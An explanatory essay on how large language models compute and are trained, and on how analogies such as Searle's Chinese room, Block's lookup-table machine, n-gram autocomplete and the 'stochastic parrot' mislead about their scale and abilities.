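# How small mental pictures of computation mislead about large neural networks

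## Language models and the small pictures used to explain them

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The networks are too big for anyone to imagine whole, so people explain them by comparing them to something small, such as a lookup table, the autocomplete on a phone, a parrot, or a person in a room following rules. Many people also draw conclusions from these pictures about how far the technology can go. How much to trust those conclusions depends on how well the pictures predict what models do, and judging that requires some knowledge of how the models work.

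### From text to the next token

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model whose developers publish its dimensions, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*).

The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in this model. This step really is a table lookup, since the same token always gets the same list. The lists then pass through 61 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens' lists into each token's list, in proportions that depend on the text. A second operation then transforms each list separately. Both operations work by multiplying and adding, and most of the multipliers are the model's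 parameters, which are numbers set by training. The parameters stay fixed while the model is in use, but the lists come out differently for every input. For example, the word "bank" enters the first layer as the same list whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, but the last layer produces quite different lists for it in the two cases.

From the final list the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

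*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)),

where *n* is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The tide comes in twice a", and suppose for simplicity that only three tokens exist: "day" with a score of 3, "week" with 1 and "year" with 0. The probabilities come to about 84%, 11% and 4%. A program picks one token according to these odds, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. In the basic procedure a reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 runs.

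### Pretraining and post-training

The parameters start as random numbers, and pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts them automatically. The procedure gives the network a stretch of existing text and computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the loss would be 0.17 if the next token were "day" and about 3.2 if it were "year". Calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter so that the average loss falls slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed up to 94 million tokens for each update of its parameters, so the whole run took roughly 350,000 updates or more.

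Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later.

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given, even a question. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 attack on the autocomplete picture, a columnist demonstrates this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that had only been pretrained. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", the model continued the sentence with an invented politician, "the first president ever to resign under fire". When the columnist added a request for an answer in iambic pentameter,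 the model produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. It did not follow the request because, in ordinary text, a phrase like that is seldom followed by a poem.

Post-training changes this. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict good responses to example instructions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure raises the probability of the token choices in the better answers. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek-AI first made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, training each on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the specialists'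 probabilities. Post-training also taught the model to write out intermediate working before an answer, at any of several lengths. Each extra token requires another run of the network, so longer working means more computation on the question.

People disagree about how much each stage of training contributes. The columnist at The Argument thinks almost all the intelligent behaviour of today's models comes from work done after pretraining. A reader replied under the column that every language model at every stage is a next-token predictor, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information is already in the pretrained model.

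A post-trained model, like a pretrained one, outputs only a probability for each possible next token. After pretraining, a high probability means that the token would be likely in text of this kind. After reinforcement learning, the probability also reflects which choices led to answers that scored well, and an answer can score well without resembling anything in the training text.

The reader also has a point about pretraining, since a strong pretrained model has a good deal of ability that a question without examples fails to bring out. The GPT-2 samples don't show this because GPT-2 is a weak model as well as one without post-training, as the columnist admits. When DeepSeek-AI tested V4-Pro before any post-training, with eight solved problems placed before each new one, it got 92.6% of a standard set of school arithmetic problems right. The line between pretraining and post-training has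 also blurred, since DeepSeek now mixes data on carrying out tasks into the later part of pretraining.

### Current sizes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, do not publish those models' parameter counts, so the figures below come from companies that release their models openly. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 190,000 years to read that much, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. In October 2026 the French company Mistral previewed another trillion-parameter model (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The largest of these models is Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) introduced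 in *Kimi K3* as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

Such a network uses only a small part of its parameters to process each token. Each layer of V4-Pro contains 384 sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks six of them for each token, along with one that is always active. The model therefore uses 49 billion parameters per token, about 3% of the total. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, according to its model card.

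A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to process each token. This estimate is too low for very long documents because it leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Operations per token (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion |
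| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion |

In order-of-magnitude terms, a large open model in 2026 has a trillion or more parameters, was trained on tens of trillions of tokens, and performs about a hundred billion operations to produce each new token.

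Extra parameters improve some abilities more than others. DeepSeek-AI compared its two models right after pretraining. On a set of short factual questions, the smaller model, V4-Flash, scored 30.1% and the larger, V4-Pro, scored 55.2%. On school arithmetic problems, they scored 90.8% and 92.6%. The arithmetic gap is small partly because there is little room to improve above 90%. Still, the gap on factual questions is what one would expect if a large share of the parameters serves as storage, and to that extent people who compare a model to a table are right.

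### Intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment built to draw out a gut judgement. He introduced it in *The milk of human intentionality* (Dennett, 1980), a commentary on John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Dennett meant the term as a criticism, because he thought Searle had offered an intuition pump in place of a proper argument.

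Dennett told the editor John Brockman (1996), in *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"*, that intuition pumps are fine when people use them correctly and that the great works of philosophy are full of them. His examples include Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon, all of them "technically full of holes but utterly memorable". Dennett also liked to make his own, including one that compares the mind to software running on the brain, much as a word processor runs on a computer. The danger is that people mistake the story for an argument. An intuition pump makes them feel they have seen the point, and the feeling is just as strong when the story leaves out something that matters.

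Small pictures of language models can work in the same way, and three of them come up constantly.

A lookup table stores an answer for each input and computes nothing. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one large enough to carry on a conversation. Someone who thinks of a language model as a lookup table will expect it to do well where the training text contains the answer and to fail elsewhere.

In its simplest form, a phone's autocomplete suggests the next word using counts of which words tend to follow the last few. Someone who pictures a language model this way would naturally expect its text to sound right from one phrase to the next but lose coherence over longer passages.

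In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot". A parrot repeats what it has heard without knowing what it means, and "stochastic" means governed by chance. In this picture, a model can rearrange what people have written but cannot add to it.

In each case people form the expectation quickly and feel sure of it, because they know roughly what tables, phones and parrots can do. That knowledge applies to a network with a trillion parameters only if the network shares whatever limits those smaller things, and the picture alone doesn't show whether it does.

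### How it works, whether it understands, what it will be able to do

Arguments from small pictures tend to conflate claims about how the machine works, whether it understands anything, and what it will be able to do. Tyler Austin Harper's June 2025 article in *The Atlantic* is an example, judging by the passages that the columnist at The Argument quotes. Harper wrote that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", which is a claim about mechanism, and that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. According to the columnist, Harper then promoted the article as a rebuttal of the idea that AI will soon transform employment. That is a claim about ability, which neither the claim about mechanism nor the one about understanding establishes.

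A simple description of the mechanism can also lead to unsupported praise. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a guide for the general public, DeepSeek explains that its models work by predicting the next token. The same paragraph credits them with a "deep understanding of language structure", which nothing in the description of the mechanism supports.

GPT-2 and Claude both produce one token at a time from a set of probabilities. While the columnist was collecting GPT-2's ramblings about Mrs. Taylor, Claude was in another window rewriting parts of a video game. It found a screenshot of an error message, worked out why the game had crashed and fixed the fault. The phrase "predicts the next word" fits both systems, so nobody can use it alone to predict which of them will be able to fix a video game. To predict that, one has to know what computation produces the probabilities,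 which the phrase doesn't describe.

Searle's story also shows the difference between understanding and ability. Searle assumes that the man in the room gives correct answers, good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the narrow conclusion that a program may make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding. A person could accept this and still expect computers to match human experts at any task with a written answer. Whether models understand, or are conscious, may be the deeper question, but philosophers have argued over Searle's room since 1980 and no laboratory result has settled the argument.

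Claims about ability are different, because events can show them to be wrong. Another reader of the column objected that Anthropic's programming tool "can't really operate GUI software" (programs with windows and buttons). In July 2026, Kimi's model card listed scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 84.8% for Kimi K3 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model carries out tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. On a newer version of the test, they scored 66.1% and 58.3% respectively. The reader may have been right about the tool at the time, but these results show that the claim can be measured and that whether it is true can change within months.

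This report therefore judges a small picture by how well it predicts what models turn out to be able to do. A picture rarely gives a prediction by itself. "It is only autocomplete" predicts nothing until somebody adds "and so it will never prove a theorem". If that prediction fails, the added step may be at fault, and a person who likes the picture can reject the step and keep the picture. The most important cases are predictions that someone made publicly before the result was known, in terms specific enough to be proved wrong.

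## The Chinese room, and the objection that it hides speed and size

Searle's story of the man with the Chinese rulebook is probably the best-known small picture of a computer. Although it concerns understanding and not ability, it can affect what people expect of machines, because they can picture it when they hear that a computer only follows rules. Critics have complained since the early 1980s that it leaves out how large such a program would have to be and how fast it would have to run.

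### Leibniz's mill

The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) used a similar picture in the *Monadology*. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find nothing to explain a perception, "only parts which work one upon another" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and that no machine could have it.

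A walk through an enlarged brain gives the same result. A visitor walking between the neurons would see squirts of chemicals at best. Leibniz could accept this, since he did not think that matter perceives. But anyone who believes that brains think has to admit that thinking can happen where a visitor sees no sign of it.

In twentieth-century examples, people took the place of the mill's moving parts. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 about a "paper machine", a program in ordinary language that a person carries out by hand. Someone could play chess this way without knowing that the symbols stood for chess moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium, and each does small calculations on binary numbers and passes the results to a neighbour. The next day they learn that they spent four hours translating one sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero takes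 this as proof that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

### Searle's argument

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about programs written by Roger Schank's group at Yale. These programs answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could answer that he did not, although that fact isn't in the story. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

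He then imagined himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back, identifying each symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he returns answers. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he understands only the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. But he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

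Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, laid the argument out as axioms. In slightly plainer words they are:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols, and the rules make no reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. A thought about the last election is about the election.
3. Syntax by itself is not the same thing as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
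4. Therefore a program by itself is not a mind and is not enough to produce one.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third step. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he left open whether people could build a thinking machine out of other materials. He claimed that such a machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's, and that a program alone cannot supply them.

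### The systems reply

The most common answer to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he still would not understand Chinese.

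Some philosophers think this would put two minds in one head. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, makes the point with a toothache. Suppose that running a certain program produced the experience of a toothache, and that a man ran the program by hand. Nobody would expect the man's own tooth to start hurting. Any pain would belong to a separate subject that his work had created. In the same way, the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that nobody understands it.

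Searle had anticipated a version of this. He said that the two supposed subsystems are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this assumes what is in dispute, which is whether the Chinese subsystem understands anything more. Searle accused his opponents of making the same mistake by simply insisting that the system must understand. The debate about understanding has more or less stalled at this point.

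### How large the rulebook would be

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter's commentary on the article gives the fullest early statement of the complaint about scale. He thought that Searle changes programs partway through the story. The reader first pictures a person working through a program like Schank's, which could answer a limited range of questions in a few domains. Even that would take days, weeks or months of extremely boring work. Searle then switches, without saying so, to a program that can pass for a Chinese speaker on any subject. Hofstadter guessed that such a program would fill millions or billions of pages. He argued that a reader who kept this in mind would realise that nearly all of the understanding must lie in the pages and almost none in the man.

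No such program existed to measure in 1981, and as late as 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper called the idea of one science fiction. Programs that converse fluently in Chinese are now ordinary products, so we can put a real one in the room, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performs 98 billion operations per token. Printed 500 to a page, its 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 3.2 billion pages, or 6.4 million volumes of 500 pages each, so Hofstadter's guess was a good one.

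A man who did one operation every second without sleeping would need about 3,100 years to produce a single token. One of Searle's example answers is "My favorite is blue, but I also like green a lot." If that came to fifteen tokens, he would need about 47,000 years to produce it, not counting the time spent on the question. Using the 1,400 students in Mickevich's stadium would not help much. At one step per second each, they would complete about 20 million steps in four hours, roughly one five-thousandth of the work for one token.

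The rules would also differ from those in the story. Under Searle's sample rule, the man takes a sign from one basket and puts it next to a sign from another, which sounds like matching. In V4-Pro's rulebook, nearly every instruction would be to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The man would handle Chinese characters only at the beginning and the end.

None of these figures affects Searle's third axiom, as he said himself when the objection first appeared. Reviewing *The Mind's I* for The New York Review of Books in April 1982, he called the point that no normal human being could memorise the program "quite true, but also quite irrelevant", because syntax alone does not produce semantics. He also complained that Hofstadter and Dennett had misquoted his "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper", a mistake they repeated five times.

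The quarrel over the misquotation was about size. In the June exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett apologised for the error but said that "bits of paper" also made the rest of the system sound trivial. A man with some bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a man alone. Dennett suggested thinking instead of a system made up of a man and the Library of Congress with its staff, which might well have powers that none of its parts has. Searle answered that he had always assumed a very large number of bits of paper. He said the paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain, however big the program, and that even a system the size of the Library of Congress has no way to attach a meaning to any symbol.

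Searle's answer is consistent. If handling symbols can never produce meaning, then doing it 98 billion times per token won't either. But then the principle supports his conclusion, and the story of the room adds very little. Searle seems to have accepted this, at least in part. *Fast Thinking* (Dennett, 1987) quotes a passage in which he describes the story as a reminder of a "rather obvious point". Readers who don't already find the point obvious get only the feeling that nothing in the room could understand Chinese. That feeling comes from picturing a man with some baskets and a book. Anyone who pictures him taking a thousand steps to answer the question about colours underestimates the number of steps by a factor of more than a billion.

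### Turning the knobs

Hofstadter proposed a way to find out what such a feeling depends on. He treated Searle's story as one setting of a machine that generates thought experiments and has five knobs: the material of the simulation, the level of detail at which it copies the brain, its physical size, the kind of "demon" that carries out the steps, and the demon's speed. The philosopher John Haugeland had already described a case with very different settings. A woman's neurons can no longer signal one another, but a tiny, extremely fast demon in her head stimulates each neuron exactly when a signal should have arrived, so her brain carries on as if it were healthy.

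| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | The firing of neurons |
| Physical size | A room | A brain |
| Demon | A human being | A minute creature |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with the brain |

Most people would say that the woman still understands what she hears, and Searle agreed. The demon's own ignorance seems irrelevant. Hofstadter then imagined enlarging the woman's brain to the size of the Earth, so that the demon becomes as big as a person, and slowing the demon to a human pace. The demon is now a human-sized worker slowly following instructions that mean nothing to him, much like the man in Searle's room. If the woman understood before the change, it is hard to see why making her bigger and slower would stop her from understanding.

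Hofstadter also had an explanation for why readers of Searle's story side with the man. The man is their size, speaks their language and works at about their speed. The Chinese speaker whom he simulates gives one answer per century, "with luck", and it is very hard to identify with somebody like that. (For V4-Pro, one answer per century would be several hundred times too fast.)

In his review, Searle said that the woman understands because the demon has restored the specific causal powers of a human brain, and that this does not commit him to accepting that a system made of just any substance could have a mind. His other examples fit this answer. In one from the 1980 article, a man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle denied that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. The level of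 detail is about the same as in Haugeland's case, so his verdict depends only on the material.

That position is coherent, but a reader may share the verdict for a different reason. Adjusting the knobs is a way to check. Searle and his opponents, except Dennett (discussed below), agree that speed and size should not affect whether a computation amounts to understanding. So if a reader becomes less sure that the room understands nothing once the man works quickly, part of the original certainty came from his slowness.

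The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole reverses the picture. He imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and fully aware of what it does. Cole argues that these neurons would find it implausible that they were producing somebody who understands English by squirting chemicals at one another. They would be wrong, and their position resembles that of the man in the room.

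### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle with a parallel argument whose conclusion everyone knows is false. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they imagine an opponent of James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The opponent argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are neither luminance nor enough to produce it. The opponent concludes that electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light. To illustrate the third premise, the opponent describes a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the man is making electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black.

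The demonstration fails because the man moves the magnet too slowly to make visible light, by a factor that the Churchlands round to 10¹⁵. A wave's length is the speed of light divided by its frequency, so if he moves the magnet up and down once a second, the waves are 300,000 kilometres long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Visible light oscillates roughly 400 to 800 trillion times a second, and its waves are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. Slowness also makes the waves extremely weak. For a small source of fixed strength, the radiated power falls with at least the fourth power of the frequency, so slowing the source by a factor of 10¹⁵ cuts the power by a factor of 10⁶⁰ or more, leaving too little for any eye to detect.

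Maxwell could point all of this out, and his opponent could reply that frequency is irrelevant because the room already contains everything the theory says is essential to light. The Churchlands think Searle makes the same mistake. He tells his readers that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese and takes this as evidence about what symbol manipulation can produce, although nobody yet has a good theory of how meaning arises. They compare him with earlier thinkers who found a true theory unimaginable. Bishop Berkeley could not see how waves in air could be sound, and Goethe could not see how small particles could be light.

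The Churchlands say the room contains light too feeble to notice. A physicist would more naturally call the magnet's waves extremely low-frequency radio and reserve the word "light" for frequencies near the visible range. On that usage, the room is dark because the magnet is slow. Either way, we can't infer from the darkness at one oscillation a second what would happen at 500 trillion.

Searle rejected the analogy, arguing that light is explained by physical causes, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers and could stand for anything. The man in the room might read the Chinese symbols as chess moves, and somebody looking through the window might read them as stock-market predictions. He said that if the Churchlands appeal to the physics of the computer, they are no longer defending strong AI, which holds that the physics does not matter.

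The Chinese room argument counts against anyone who thinks that a program in the abstract could have a mind, but much less against someone who thinks that a mind depends on how a physical machine behaves when it runs the program. David Chalmers parodied the argument by applying it to baking. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake. Dennett holds a similar view. He says in *Fast Thinking* that programming an object reorganises how each of its physical states leads to the next, and that this reorganisation could give the object a mind.

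The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They also expected traditional rule-based AI to fail, because it was slow and clumsy at things brains do easily. They had more hope for neural networks, which they thought Searle's argument did not cover because such networks do not work by applying rules to symbols. Searle responded with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections. The Churchlands objected to its size. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of more than 1,000 connections each, so with one person for every neuron and one child running messages for every connection, the gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population.

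Searle was right, though, that the thought experiment also applies to a network, because one person can do in sequence whatever many units do at once. The man who spends 3,100 years on each of V4-Pro's tokens is an example. This leaves the earlier question of whether the man's ignorance proves anything about the network.

### Whether a slow thinker thinks

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker reused the luminous room and drew a simpler lesson from it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that the man with the magnet slows the waves until people no longer see them as light, and that anyone who trusts the demonstration will wrongly conclude that fast waves are not light either. Pinker says Searle has likewise slowed a mind's computations until people no longer think of them as understanding. On his account, people are used to understanding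 that happens quickly and fail to recognise it at another speed.

Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence because an animal or a robot has to work out what is happening around it in time to act. The speed it needs depends on its surroundings. In a universe where everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Dennett asked readers to imagine two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Both would compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. He was willing to call the fast machine a mind, but not the slow one.

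Dennett also speculated that if neurons use fast chemical reactions inside the cell, electronic computers might never be able to keep up with a brain. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the day could manage. He did not claim to know that electronics would fall short, but he thought it would be foolish to bet against the possibility. He was prepared to bet that anything as clever in real time as C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it. Electronic hardware has since turned out to be fast enough for written conversation, at least.

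Dennett's argument bears most directly on ability. Searle stipulates that nobody outside can tell the man's answers from a native speaker's. A man working at human speed could never meet that condition, because his questioners would die long before he finished the first character. He would have to work trillions of times faster than any human, and then he would no longer resemble the patient clerk in the picture. So the clerk is a poor guide to what a fast machine with the same program could do. Searle does not seem to have taken up this argument. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett complained that Searle's only response to the 1987 article had been to declare its points irrelevant.

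Maudlin, writing about consciousness, takes the opposite view of slowness. He considers a computer that goes through one step every thousand years and spends 999 of those years in pieces, with its parts scattered far apart, yet still carries out the same computation. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, then a conscious episode is spread out over billions of years. Maudlin finds this "exceedingly odd" but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection. He also dismisses the feeling that windmills and beer cans could not be conscious, writing that he "cannot think of one reason to accord those intuitions any weight". He still rejects strong AI, and his main argument in the article is that no computational theory of consciousness can be right, for reasons unrelated to speed.

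Understanding seems to work the same way. If people met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than humans, they would not conclude that humans had never understood their own languages. This makes Dennett's decision to withhold the word "mind" from the slow machine harder to defend, but it doesn't affect his point about guiding a body, or Pinker's argument. If slowness makes no difference to whether a system understands, but makes people much less willing to say that it does, their unwillingness is poor evidence that it doesn't.

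The objection from speed and size therefore shows only that people should give little weight to the feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese, because that feeling depends on a picture that is wrong about speed and size by many orders of magnitude. It does not follow that the room understands. Critics who agree that Searle's picture misleads still disagree about the room. The Churchlands say it does not understand, while Hofstadter places the understanding in the system as a whole. Someone who accepts Searle's third axiom on other grounds can also accept everything in this section about scale.

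### How well people judge large quantities

Psychologists have found that people are bad at judging large quantities even when no machine is involved. David Landy and colleagues asked American adults to mark numbers on a line that ran from a thousand to a billion. A million belongs about a thousandth of the way along the line. About half the participants placed numbers roughly where they belonged. Nearly all the others put a million close to the middle, some 500 times too far along, as if thousand, million and billion were evenly spaced. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially. Their estimates fell far short, and everyday experience with growing quantities did not reduce the error.

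These results make it more plausible that readers misjudge the Chinese room, because they show that many educated people have no working sense of how much larger a billion is than a million. But the participants were judging numbers, and someone could place numbers badly on a number line and still be right about what computers can do. The results bear on the Chinese room only if people who misplace a million also misjudge what a trillion simple operations can do together.

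An experimenter could test that assumption directly by turning Hofstadter's knobs one at a time. Several groups of people would read the same story about a rulebook, with only the speed of the work changed in one version, the size of the book in another and the material in a third. Each group would say whether anything in the story understands Chinese and what they would expect the system to be able to do. If the answers shifted with speed or size, the experiment would have measured the effect that the critics have so far only argued for. If they shifted only with the material, the critics would need another explanation of why so many readers find the room convincing.

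## The view that a model is a table of stored answers

Many people who hear Searle's story picture the rulebook as a long list that pairs every Chinese question with an answer, although his rules were more complicated. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published a year after Searle's article, described a machine that would work from a list. The table is the easiest of the small pictures to check, because anyone can work out how much storage a table of a given size would need.

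### Block's machine

Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block set out to describe a system that has this capacity but no intelligence.

Block starts with all the strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team of programmers picks out those that read as conversations in which at least one party makes sense, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin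 with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A more compact version arranges the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply for each remark the judge might make.

If the programmers have done their job, Block's machine replies sensibly for the whole hour. Block nevertheless thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He did not require the processing to resemble a human's, and accepted that there could be intelligent Martians whose minds worked quite differently.

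McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects Block's verdict that the machine is not intelligent, which most philosophers accept. If scientists had a program that modelled a person's mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table, without any programmers having to think up replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, so we cannot rule out that it is intelligent.

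This dispute hardly matters for predicting what machines can do, because both sides assume that the table replies as well as a person would. People who call a language model a table usually want to conclude that it will fail where a person would succeed. Block's argument doesn't support that conclusion, because he stipulates that his table is complete. They need the further claim that a model's table contains only what its training text supplied.

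### Shannon's word tables

A more practical kind of table records which words follow which. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published sentences he had generated this way, using a book instead of compiling a table. He chose a word, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it. Then he did the same with the new word. One result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Each pair of neighbouring words sounds natural, but the whole is nonsense.

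An n-gram model does this with counts. If *n* is 3, it estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it:

*P*(*c* after *a b*) = (number of times *a b c* occurs) / (number of times *a b* occurs).

If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "tea" comes next 400 times, a model based on these counts gives "tea" a probability of 40%. If the phrase never occurs, such models commonly use counts for shorter phrases instead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces these models to a 1949 memorandum in which Warren Weaver drew on Shannon's ideas and proposed using statistics to translate between languages.

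Longer phrases give more coherent text, but each extra word multiplies the size of the table by the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 3 × 10²³ phrases of five words. Most of the longer phrases never occur in any collection of text, so their counts are zero. Shannon stopped at pairs of words because triples would have taken an enormous amount of work.

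### Retrieving and blending

The strongest modern form of the view holds that a model retrieves and blends pieces of memorised material, rather than looking up whole conversations in a table. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote that nothing in how language models are trained and used suggests that they can do "any type of principled reasoning". He called what they do approximate retrieval. A database returns the exact record requested, whereas a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word. The model therefore isn't guaranteed to reproduce anything exactly, but it can respond to new inputs.

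Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference between exact and approximate lookup with two English–French translators. The exact one pairs "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, and has no answer for "kitty". The approximate one compares the letter pairs in the input with those in the stored words. Since "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", it returns *chaton*, a good translation of a word that was not in its table.

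The AI researcher François Chollet describes a richer version, in which the model stores programs as well as facts. A program is a procedure, such as turning prose into verse or summarising a contract. A prompt acts as a query that fetches a program, and because the programs lie in a continuous space, the model can also use the points between them. It could summarise a contract in verse even if nobody had written such a summary. On this view, a model can do a good deal that is new, and should fail only when a task needs a procedure that no combination of stored ones supplies.

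There is plenty of evidence that models store a great deal. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, mention that some commercial models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book from the first few tokens of chapter one. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which neural networks learned the answers to millions of examples that researchers had labelled at random, which left nothing to learn but the answers. They also note that a model may have seen an exam question during training, in which case its correct answer is no better evidence of intelligence than a correct answer from a student who has found the answer key. They suggest treating Block's machine as the null hypothesis about language models, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. This seems a good rule that doesn't prejudge the outcome, and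 Millière and Buckner themselves think the evidence shows that models are more than such machines.

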